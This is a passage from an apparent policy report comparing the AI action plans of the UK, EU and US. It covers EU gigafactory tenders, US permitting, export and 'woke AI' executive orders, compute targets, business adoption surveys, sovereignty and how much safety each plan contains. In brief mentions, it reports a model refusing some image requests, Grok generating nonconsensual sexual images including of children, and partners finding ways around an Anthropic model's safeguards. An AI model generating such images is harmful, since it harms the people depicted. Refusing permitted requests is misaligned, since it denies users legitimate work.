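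When the call opened, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the spending, telling reporters that access to computing power on this scale was "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Associated Press. That argument does not show that the money will arrive. The tender documents address this by making public bodies a "strategic anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases should make private investors more willing to pay for the rest. A consortium that starts with a few large customers must also have a plan, with dates, for bringing in more European ones. To secure hardware supplies, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the US, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters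 may make shortages less likely, but they do not reduce the dependence on American chips.

Investors had not yet shown that they accepted these terms. In September 2025 von der Leyen called the private sector's early response "overwhelming". Bidding was due to close on 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline suggests that bidders needed more time, but it is weak evidence that nobody was interested, because consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) also lists a deadline of 4 February 2027.

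Under the original schedule, EuroHPC would choose the winners by early 2027 and construction would start that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives a target opening date of mid-2028, more than three years after the plan, and the extended bidding makes that date harder to meet. The delay matters because frontier developers keep using more compute. Clifford's figures imply that their use grew about sixfold a year from 2019 to 2024. Newer processors are more powerful, and consortia may build above the minimum size, but a site designed for the needs of April 2025 could be well behind the frontier by the time it opens.

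## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

Donald Trump called for the American plan three days after he returned to office. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14179, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan to do so. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Sacks was Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, and Rubio was secretary of state and national security adviser. They drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the plan.

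The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. It has 30 policy headings under three "pillars":

| Pillar | Headings | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI Innovation | 15 | Deregulation, adoption, open models, science, workers, defence |
| Build American AI Infrastructure | 8 | Permits, electricity, chips, secure data centres, cybersecurity |
| Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security | 7 | Exports, export controls, frontier-model testing, biosecurity |

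The White House counts more than 90 actions under these headings. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, counts 103. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, covering data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. These orders gave agencies instructions and deadlines for carrying out parts of the plan.

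### A race for dominance

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economically and militarily. They compare this competition to the space race. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies the rival as China, and Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio do complain about China's faster growth in electricity supply and its companies' influence on international standards.

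Growth and dominance sometimes require different policies. A country that only wants growth can sell chips to anyone who will pay, but one that also wants to stay ahead has a reason to refuse sales that would help other countries' AI industries grow. Export controls cost American companies revenue, so the AI Action Plan's support for tighter controls is the clearest sign that its goal was dominance as well as growth.

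America's AI Action Plan does not explain why the largest ecosystem would set the standards. The claim is plausible because companies often build on the technology that their customers and suppliers already use. But a smaller ecosystem could also spread its technology widely by giving models away, and the plan says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

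### Permits, land and power

America's AI Action Plan says that American permitting rules make it almost impossible to build data centres, chip factories and power stations fast enough. Several of its remedies concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can skip the detailed study if it has a "categorical exclusion" for that type of action, meaning it has found that such actions normally have no significant effect on the environment. The plan recommends that agencies create new exclusions for data centres and adopt one another's existing ones.

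The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, 2025) gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions from environmental review that could help data center projects. It also requires them to presume that a grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A developer could therefore receive a large federal loan without the loan itself triggering a review.

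The order applies to large AI data centres and to the infrastructure they depend on, such as transmission lines, power equipment and chip plants. A project qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its main backer has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it

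The American threshold is low enough to include most of the largest projects, since Britain's Growth Zone at Culham was to start at 100 megawatts. The order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal but not wind or solar, which fits the Action Plan's promise to reject "radical climate dogma".

Qualifying projects can also use FAST-41, a fast-track process that Congress created in 2015. An agency reports a project to the federal permitting council, whose director can publish the project's review timetable on a public dashboard. The director then tries to move eligible projects to full FAST-41 coverage, under which officials coordinate the permits and hold each agency to its dates. Projects still need permits under FAST-41, so it helps most when agencies are slow or poorly coordinated.

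The order also opens federal land to developers. The Interior and Energy departments can authorise data centres on sites they identify, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases. The Environmental Protection Agency has to find polluted or abandoned sites that developers could reuse.

The AI Action Plan recommends that grid operators keep existing power stations open and draw on backup generators when demand peaks. It also recommends upgrading transmission lines and finding ways for large customers to use less power at critical times. For new supply, it favours sources that operators can turn on when needed, including advanced geothermal and nuclear power. It does not estimate how much capacity the country needs, so it is hard to judge whether these measures would be enough.

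The plan asks for fairly little on chips. It recommends that the office running the government's semiconductor subsidies seek a better return for taxpayers and drop conditions unrelated to making chips. A month later, the government made a much larger intervention by agreeing to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026). That deal is very different from the private-sector-led growth that the plan promises.

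Companies that expected to benefit welcomed the plan. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the chip designer Arm predicts faster construction of data centres, and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, supports the permitting reforms. The White House selected these comments, so they are poor evidence of general opinion.

### A "try-first" culture

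The US AI Action Plan argues that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, now limits AI's benefits more than a shortage of models or tools. It attributes slow adoption to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry.

America's AI Action Plan proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI tools under a regulator's supervision and share the results. The Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would help run them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with industries such as healthcare and farming on standards, and would measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

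America's AI Action Plan calls for more training in AI skills, tax-free reimbursement when employers pay for that training, and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. It also proposes a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs. The plan says AI will complement workers rather than replace them, but the retraining measures imply that AI will replace some.

America's AI Action Plan calls for the federal government to adopt AI quickly. Every agency would provide frontier language models, with training, to all employees whose work could benefit. A shared purchasing system would let agencies choose among several models. The Defense Department would list tasks that AI could take over and automate each one permanently once the automated version worked. It would also sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing power in a national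 emergency.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. America's AI Action Plan argues that start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, that hospitals or agencies can run them without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and that researchers need access to the weights for some experiments. The plan also aims for the open models that other countries adopt to be American. It leaves each developer to decide whether to release its weights.

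The Action Plan's main idea for helping developers of open models is a better market for compute. Buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with a large cloud provider, which many start-ups and universities cannot afford. The plan compares compute to commodities such as oil or grain, which traders can buy for immediate use on a spot market or at an agreed price for later delivery on a forward market. Similar markets for compute might let small buyers purchase only what they need.

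The Wilson Center found no such federal market by August 2026, although NVIDIA and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements that month to create platforms for financing compute. Direct support has gone better. The National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a set of fully open models for scientists, according to the House Science Committee. A federal programme that began in 2024 and gives researchers access to compute, data and models has supported more than 600 teams.

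### Exports and export controls

The authors want allies to build on American chips, cloud services and models. If the US does not meet the demand, they argue, other countries will turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), or Executive Order 14320, set up a programme to prevent this, which works as follows:

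1. A group of companies proposes a "full-stack" package containing hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular uses.
2. It names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who would build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants.
3. The Commerce Department consults other departments and designates the best proposals as priority packages.
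4. Federal agencies support those packages with tools such as loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. American companies already sell chips and cloud services worldwide, so a long list of approved packages would not show that the programme had increased exports. A better test would be whether federal support brought in customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese technology or nothing.

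The AI Action Plan combines this sales campaign with tighter controls on what rivals can buy. It recommends that officials explore features that reveal a chip's location, so that the government could detect chips moved to a prohibited country. It also proposes more checks in places where chips are likely to be diverted, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The US and its allies already control the major chipmaking systems, but many of the parts remain uncontrolled.

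Export controls work poorly if a company in another country can supply the same product. America's AI Action Plan therefore calls on allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends that the US use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This is an open threat to friendly governments, but it concerns their exports, not their safety rules. On international AI governance, the plan calls for diplomats to argue against "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct.

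### Ideological bias and federal contracts

The AI Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It recommends that CAISI check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also calls for the government to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

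The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) sets out the purchasing rule. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must include both principles in new contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in time, the vendor pays for removing the system.

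The administration justifies the order partly by citing past failures. According to the order, one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other groups. The order says that although the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, it has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones. A supporter would see this as the government setting a quality standard for what it buys.

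The main objection is to the order's definition of bias. The only ideology the order names is DEI, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism that social scientists study and disagree about. A model that summarised this research accurately could meet the truth-seeking principle and still look biased to an official. The rule could also affect private users, because developers may find it cheaper to sell everyone the version they make for the government. Supporters and critics of the order can both want neutral models and still disagree about whether a political administration should judge neutrality.

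The order's effect depends on enforcement, and its terms are milder than its title suggests. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The order also allows for technical limitations and for exceptions in national security systems. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued its guidance in December 2025, three weeks late. The guidance sets a minimum and an enhanced level of disclosure. Officials still have much discretion, and a vendor that fears losing a contract may go further than the rule requires.

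The two principles also omit harms unrelated to ideology or accuracy. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, raised one at its January 2026 hearing on the plan. Lofgren (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, pointed out that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had recently generated thousands of sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. She objected that the government was paying Musk for Grok, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

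### Delivery to late 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The Wilson Center checked progress after thirteen:

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
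| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

A recommendation counted as complete once an agency had published the required administrative output, such as guidance, so even the seven completed recommendations may not have changed much in practice. But some of the work on the 33 that the auditors could not verify may be secret or internal, so those are not necessarily failures.

#### Permits, land and electricity

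Two data centre projects had received FAST-41 coverage by August 2026, one in Richmond and one in Ohio. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites for data centres the day after the plan came out, and one company was negotiating a lease at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers let data centres use a simpler permit for work that affects waterways. The auditors found no completed data centre, no new power supply and no measurable fall in permitting times that they could attribute to the plan.

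The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion to upgrade transmission lines. In October 2025 it proposed reviews of under 60 days for data centres that bring their own power supply or agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain. Federal regulators have since ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. These steps could matter a great deal, but there was no evidence by August that connections had become faster.

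The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy credits the administration with trillions of dollars of investment in AI infrastructure. Its largest example is Stargate, a joint venture that plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Stargate's backers announced it in January 2025, six months before the plan, and several agencies had also relaxed their environmental procedures before July. Much of this investment would probably have happened without the plan.

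#### AI in government

Adoption by federal staff has been faster. The government negotiated a year of ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 per agency, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a free platform on which agencies can test models. The Defense Department opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, to more than three million people that December. According to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, it had 1.5 million active users by June 2026, about half of those eligible.

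These numbers measure staff access, which the plan called for, but like the British figures they do not show whether public services have improved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. One of them, the agency that negotiated the discounts, will need those lessons when the introductory prices end.

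#### Exports

The Commerce Department met the order's 90-day deadline in October 2025 by publishing a website and a request for information. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told Congress in January that the formal launch was still to come. The department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June and received 78 (Department of Commerce, 2026). In November it chose 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce, for what it now calls the American SI Exports programme, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

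The chosen consortia get priority in export reviews, but their financial support is less certain. The executive order promised priority access to federal financing tools, but the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* says only that a package "may" receive benefits such as "financing referrals". As of August, the Wilson Center had found no public financing commitment for any package.

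The administration had made no major changes to Biden's chip export controls by then. In November 2026 it restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The new rule fits the plan's aims, but Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's former chief executive.

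In June 2026, security worries also led the government to temporarily limit foreigners' access to a new model from the American company Anthropic, after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) argues that the White House's handling of such vulnerabilities has departed from the plan and created uncertainty in the market. Foreign customers may hesitate to depend on American AI if Washington can cut off their access at short notice.

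#### Staff and money

At the January hearing, Democrats asked whether federal agencies still had enough staff to carry out the plan after heavy turnover (GovExec, *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact*, 2026). Scientific American reported that they also pressed Kratsios on budget cuts at science agencies. The administration replies that its 2026 budget request maintained AI research funding at key agencies. The National Science Foundation has also found $380 million for a network of automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, one of the plan's more expensive recommendations.

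## Infrastructure and adoption compared

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute target | At least 20 times more public AI compute by 2030 | Up to five gigafactories with over 100,000 processors each; total data centre capacity at least tripled in five to seven years | None |
| Planning and power | Growth Zones with faster approval and better access to power | Simpler permits for efficient projects, with environmental safeguards kept | Fewer environmental reviews, federal land, existing power stations kept open |
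| Who pays | The state for public supercomputers, companies for the rest | The EU, member states and private investors | Mostly companies |
| Adoption method | Public bodies pilot tools, then buy them at scale | Sector strategies and local advice centres | Lighter rules, supervised testing, frontier models for federal staff |
| Data policy | Open up public records through a national library | Connect data across borders and companies | Build large scientific datasets |
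| Foreign technology | Welcome foreign investors, but keep some compute under public control | Rely less on non-EU suppliers | Build on American products at home and sell them to allies |

The compute targets measure different things. British ministers count the capacity of the state's own supercomputers, while the Commission counts processors at subsidised sites and, separately, every data centre in the EU. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* sets no figure. It treats the US as already the world leader in data centre construction and computing hardware, so it concentrates on permits and electricity, which could slow private builders.

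The EU has since moved closer to the US on permits. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) reports that under the Commission's June 2026 proposal, a permit in an acceleration zone would take at most 12 months. Developers had often waited more than 48 months. Electricity is a harder problem. Blancato notes that energy costs more in the EU than in the US or China, and finds it unclear how the EU can add so many data centres without raising prices further.

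The difference in money is larger still. *The summer of AI Action Plans* (Kumar and Chhangani, 2025) reports that Microsoft alone committed $80 billion to AI data centres in 2025. That is more than three times the €20 billion the Commission hoped to raise for all its gigafactories. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its GDP, and its fiscal rules limit how much member states can borrow. The UK government has set aside £750 million for its next national AI supercomputer, due in 2030.

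The American plan has the most science-focused data policy of the three. It would make federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work, and it suggests sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land to help train biological models. Although their policies have different starting points, all three governments want secure ways for researchers to use restricted data.

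### "Run to stand still"

Clifford wrote that Britain needed its 20-fold expansion of public compute to keep up with expected growth, and called this having to "run to stand still". Two footnotes in the UK government's published plan give his assumptions that compute requirements grow fourfold every year and that by 2030 each pound spent on AI processors will buy eight times as much computation.

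At that rate, requirements grow 1,024-fold (4^5) in five years. A 20-fold expansion covers only about 2.2 years of that growth (log 20 ÷ log 4). If Britain's public supercomputers exactly met its needs in 2025, they would meet about 2% of them in 2030, even after the expansion.

Under the same assumptions, the target looks affordable. Twenty times the computation at an eighth of the price would require 2.5 times the spending on processors (20 ÷ 8). Keeping up with all the growth would require 128 times the spending (1,024 ÷ 8). Clifford also expected processors to need a quarter of the power. If he meant power per operation, the 20-fold expansion would use about five times as much electricity.

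His figures for frontier models imply even faster growth, about 6.3-fold a year, and he thought a similar rate was likely until 2029. At that rate, a 20-fold expansion would cover only 1.6 years of growth.

By Clifford's own figures, Britain would still fall behind if it met the target, though more slowly than it otherwise would. The target may still be large enough for its purpose. Clifford doesn't say whose requirements grow fourfold. The rate is close to common estimates for the largest training runs, which a university group that studies proteins or tests a model's safeguards doesn't need to match. He wanted the public machines to train several models a year and keep British research up to date, and he expected private data centres to supply most of the country's compute.

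User requests are a better guide to whether compute is scarce. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one processor running for one hour). Isambard-AI, the largest public machine, has 5,448 processors and would need about 17 months to supply that much if it did nothing else. Applicants may request more than they would use, but these requests came only from start-ups, and university researchers use the same machines.

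### How large is a gigafactory?

The Commission's increase from 25,000 processors per site to 100,000 is fourfold. Clifford assumes that compute requirements grow fourfold each year, so this increase would match one year's growth, although newer processors can also do more work each.

Private developers were already planning much larger sites. Crusoe, the builder of Stargate's first campus in Abilene, Texas, designed it for 1.2 gigawatts of power and up to 50,000 Nvidia processors in each of eight buildings, and planned to finish it in mid-2026. At full size, the campus would hold as many processors as four gigafactories of the minimum size in the April 2025 plan.

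Britain's public computing target of 420 exaFLOPs is similar in scale to a single gigafactory. Reaching it would take about 109,000 processors like those in Isambard-AI, spread over several machines. Newer processors would reduce the number.

Even if companies build all seven gigafactories now on offer, these will be a small part of Europe's computing capacity. Their minimum of 600,000 processors would need about 1.8 gigawatts at Abilene's ratio of power to processors. Blancato puts the EU's data centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2026 and the expected total for 2035 at 32 to 60 gigawatts. The gigafactories would account for roughly 4% to 9% of that growth. Private cloud companies, the largest of which are American, will probably build most of the rest.

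The UK has a similar gap between public and private compute. It hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Growth Zones can increase the share the UK hosts without changing the share it controls.

### How many businesses use AI

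Statistics offices in the UK, the EU and the US all ask businesses whether they use AI. Eurostat, the EU's office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. In September 2025, the figure was 23% of businesses in the UK, according to the Office for National Statistics, and about 10% in the US, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The US plan recommends that survey as a source for studying AI's effect on jobs.

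Differences between the surveys probably explain much of why American businesses' reported use of AI is half that of European ones. The Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat leaves out and which tend to adopt new technology more slowly. It also asked only about the previous two weeks, and only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a company whose accountants used a chatbot could answer no. Eurostat instead gives firms a list of technologies, such as text analysis and image recognition, and counts any firm that uses at least one.

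Survey wording can make a large difference. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and its figure rose within weeks from about 10% to more than 15%. Actual use is unlikely to have grown that quickly. The British survey also covers small firms, so the UK's lead over the EU may be larger than three percentage points, but the surveys differ too much to support a confident ranking.

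Changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. The EU's adoption rate rose by 6.5 percentage points in a year, and it would have to rise by 11 points every year from 2025 to reach 75% in 2030. The Commission published its Apply AI Strategy only in October 2025, so it can have contributed little to the rise so far.

None of these surveys measures how much a business gains from AI. Kumar and Chhangani cite the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, which found in 2025 that most firms reported cost savings or revenue growth of less than 10%. A high adoption rate may therefore add less to economic growth than the governments hope, at least at first.

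### American exports and European sovereignty

The US wants allies to depend on American rather than Chinese AI technology, as its export programme shows. The plan offers American technology to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and calls for AI computing at home to run on American products too.

The European Commission wrote in its plan that public buyers should prefer European suppliers of critical technologies. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" such technologies. The US and the EU both want to favour their own suppliers, and these aims conflict directly in Europe's public sector.

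Britain's position is less clear. Clifford recommended buying from several hardware companies to avoid depending on one. Ministers now talk more about control and hope to put British-designed chips in the next supercomputer. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ministers have cited national security in resisting pressure to list the capabilities Britain must have itself, and a House of Commons committee has asked them to explain what they mean by technology sovereignty.

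The UK and the EU both start out heavily dependent on American technology. Blancato estimates that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the US. Kumar and Chhangani estimate that about 70% of European digital services run on the three largest American cloud companies. They also count about forty large foundation models produced in the US in a year, fifteen in China and three in the EU.

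#### What a supplier can switch off

This dependence became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government limited foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could impose the limits again. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

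The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes the episode as the whole case for sovereign AI, because British firms had started building on a model and lost it overnight. The university hosts Isambard-AI, so it has an interest in public spending on compute. The paper also overstates its case. A British supercomputer could not have run Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Firms would have needed a good enough British model, or an open-weight one they had already downloaded.

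Cloud services carry a different risk, which public compute does help with. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School explain that foreign providers run most of Britain's AI infrastructure through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. If a provider or its government restricted access to this software, servers on British soil could become unusable. Computer Weekly reports that a British cloud company, which competes with the American providers, also told Parliament about a privacy risk. The company said the US Cloud Act lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever they store it, including in Britain, and that no law requires the provider to tell the customer.

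Chips are harder to take away, because a government that has bought and runs its own processors can usually keep using them after an export ban. But they are also harder to replace, so the government could not easily renew or expand its supply. Neither the UK nor the EU will end its dependence on American chips soon. The EU has promised to buy $40 billion of them under its trade agreement with the US. Blancato expects the Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 to increase European chip manufacturing only modestly, and notes that the EU's share of world production has stayed at 8–10% since the 1990s.

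American open-weight models could ease the conflict. Washington wants allies to adopt them. A European hospital or ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines, whatever a later US government decides. But this works only if American developers release open models good enough to replace their closed ones.

#### How far Europe will go

The Commission's proposed cloud law shows how much sovereignty it is willing to pay for. Blancato describes how American companies would fare under its four assurance levels for public-sector data:

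- **Level 1:** the large American cloud companies qualify.
- **Level 2:** they could qualify through partnerships in which a European company holds the majority.
- **Level 3:** they do not qualify unless the Commission makes an exception.
- **Level 4:** the service must be under full EU control, which would apply to only about 1% of public-sector data.

The proposal contains no general duty to buy European. Blancato attributes this to fear of American retaliation, and says that France favours a European preference while Germany wants a more open approach. Member states would enforce the levels themselves, so American companies could win contracts from more lenient states. He also warns that the acceleration zones may strengthen those companies, since they already have the money to build. The EU's growth and sovereignty policies conflict because the quickest way to triple data centre capacity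 is to let American companies build, and therefore control, much of it.

The UK has the same problem with less money and a smaller market. In October 2026, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises British ministers, warned that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The American export programme gives US allies roughly that role. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School propose that Britain take public control of the compute needed for critical national functions, and develop advanced models with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in a consortium like CERN or Airbus. The consortium could share the cost of a frontier model, but it would probably still have to train it on American-designed chips.

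## What the three plans say about safety and regulation

*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes a change of tone in Britain from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". A stronger claim is that all three plans set safety aside. Governments can write at length about safety without protecting anyone, or write little about it because an existing law already protects people. It therefore helps to check how much of each plan concerns safety, whether the measures are research, testing or binding duties, and which harms they address.

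All three governments often justify safety by its usefulness. Clifford writes that good regulation can speed up adoption, and the Commission calls the AI Act's standards "a selling point for European providers". The White House wants scientists to understand AI models better partly so that the armed forces can rely on them. These are good reasons to do safety work, but they give officials little guidance when a safety measure would slow growth.

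### How much of each plan concerns safety

How much the three plans say about safety depends on which measures count as safety measures. A narrow definition includes only measures whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce harm that AI systems could do to people. A broader one also includes measures that help institutions cope with such harm, make AI products more secure or help companies obey safety law.

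| Plan | Unit | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 50 recommendations | 2 (4%) | 4 (8%) |
| US | 30 policy headings | 4 (13%) | 8 (27%) |
| US | 103 recommended actions | 15 (15%) | 26 (25%) |
| EU | 32 key actions | 0 | 1 (3%) |

For the UK, the narrow count includes recommendation 23, on the AI Safety Institute, and recommendation 29, on tools for checking AI systems. The broad count adds two recommendations, on regulators' AI expertise and ministers' guidance to regulators.

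The four American headings in the narrow count cover evaluations, national-security testing, biosecurity, and research on understanding and controlling models. A summary of the US plan in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also highlights these subjects. The broad count adds deepfakes in court, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, secure design and incident response. Headings vary in length, but counting individual actions instead gives almost the same shares.

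Regulation is one of the EU plan's five areas, but it has only two of the plan's 32 key actions. One is an advice service for companies, which counts as a safety measure on a broad reading because a company that understands a safety law is more likely to obey it. The other is a search for ways to simplify the AI Act.

A few cases are debatable. Counting measures that protect data centres and AI companies from attack would raise the British total to five recommendations and the American total to ten headings. The American count may also be too high, because developers can use evaluations to make models more capable as well as safer.

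These figures measure how much attention the plans give a subject, and are a poor guide to the effect of their recommendations. An American recommendation to hold two meetings a year on evaluations counts as much as the British one to keep expanding an institute that started with £100 million.

### Britain: frontier rules and a way round regulators

Clifford's recommendations 23 to 30 in the UK government's plan cover regulation, safety and assurance. He calls Britain's "pro-innovation approach" a strength compared with more regulated places and wants ministers to preserve it. He accepts that the government must protect people from the most serious risks, and asks it to consider the interests of marginalised groups in particular.

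In the UK plan, Recommendation 23 matters most for safety. Clifford wants the AI Safety Institute to expand its research on model testing, the basic science of safety and society's resilience to AI. He also asks ministers to explain quickly how they will regulate frontier models. He writes that a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration that the institute has built. The institute depends on companies sharing their models voluntarily, and badly designed rules could make them more guarded, though a company could use this argument against almost any rule it disliked.

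The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommends that the government build its own assurance tools, which check that an AI system works as its maker claims. It also recommends more grants for research on AI's risks to society (Recommendation 29).

The other six recommendations have different main purposes. Recommendation 24 would loosen copyright law for AI training, and recommendation 30 concerns the future of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Recommendations 25 to 28 would give regulators more expertise but also push them to promote AI. Under recommendation 27, for example, regulators would set up supervised trials of products such as driverless vehicles and drones.

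#### Overriding a sector regulator

Recommendation 28 starts modestly. Every regulator would publish a yearly account of how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, with figures such as the time it took to decide on licences. Clifford thinks regulators might still have too little incentive to promote innovation. If the evidence showed this, he suggests, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could work like this:

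1. A company wants to test an AI product that a sector's rules forbid or hold up.
2. The central body gives the company a licence for a pilot.
3. The licence overrides the sector regulator's rules for that product.
4. The central body takes on liability for the risks.

Clifford would try this first on a small scale, with specific uses of AI.

There is a reasonable case for the idea. People tend to blame a regulator who approves a harmful product, but rarely notice when one blocks a useful product, so regulators may be too cautious. State liability would also let injured people claim against someone who could pay. But a company that did not have to pay for its mistakes would have less reason to prevent them. Clifford's suggested yearly figures also cover speed and resources but not accidents, so ministers would learn more about the harm done by excessive caution than by approving products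 too quickly.

Ministers agreed to recommendation 28, but the UK government's response addresses only the reporting requirement, which it softens. Clifford wanted to require reports from all regulators, while ministers said departments would "request" them from regulators with significant AI work. Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the proposed central body.

#### The promise of a law

Ministers went further on frontier models than Clifford, who had asked only for clarity. They promised to consult on legislation to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said they intended to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. The response gives spring 2025 as the delivery date. This was firmer than the King's Speech of July 2024, though still only a promise to consult. Ministers also wanted the law to provide "regulatory certainty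 to help kickstart growth".

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the plan created no comprehensive AI statute and that the institute's public mandate focused on serious security risks after it was renamed a month later.

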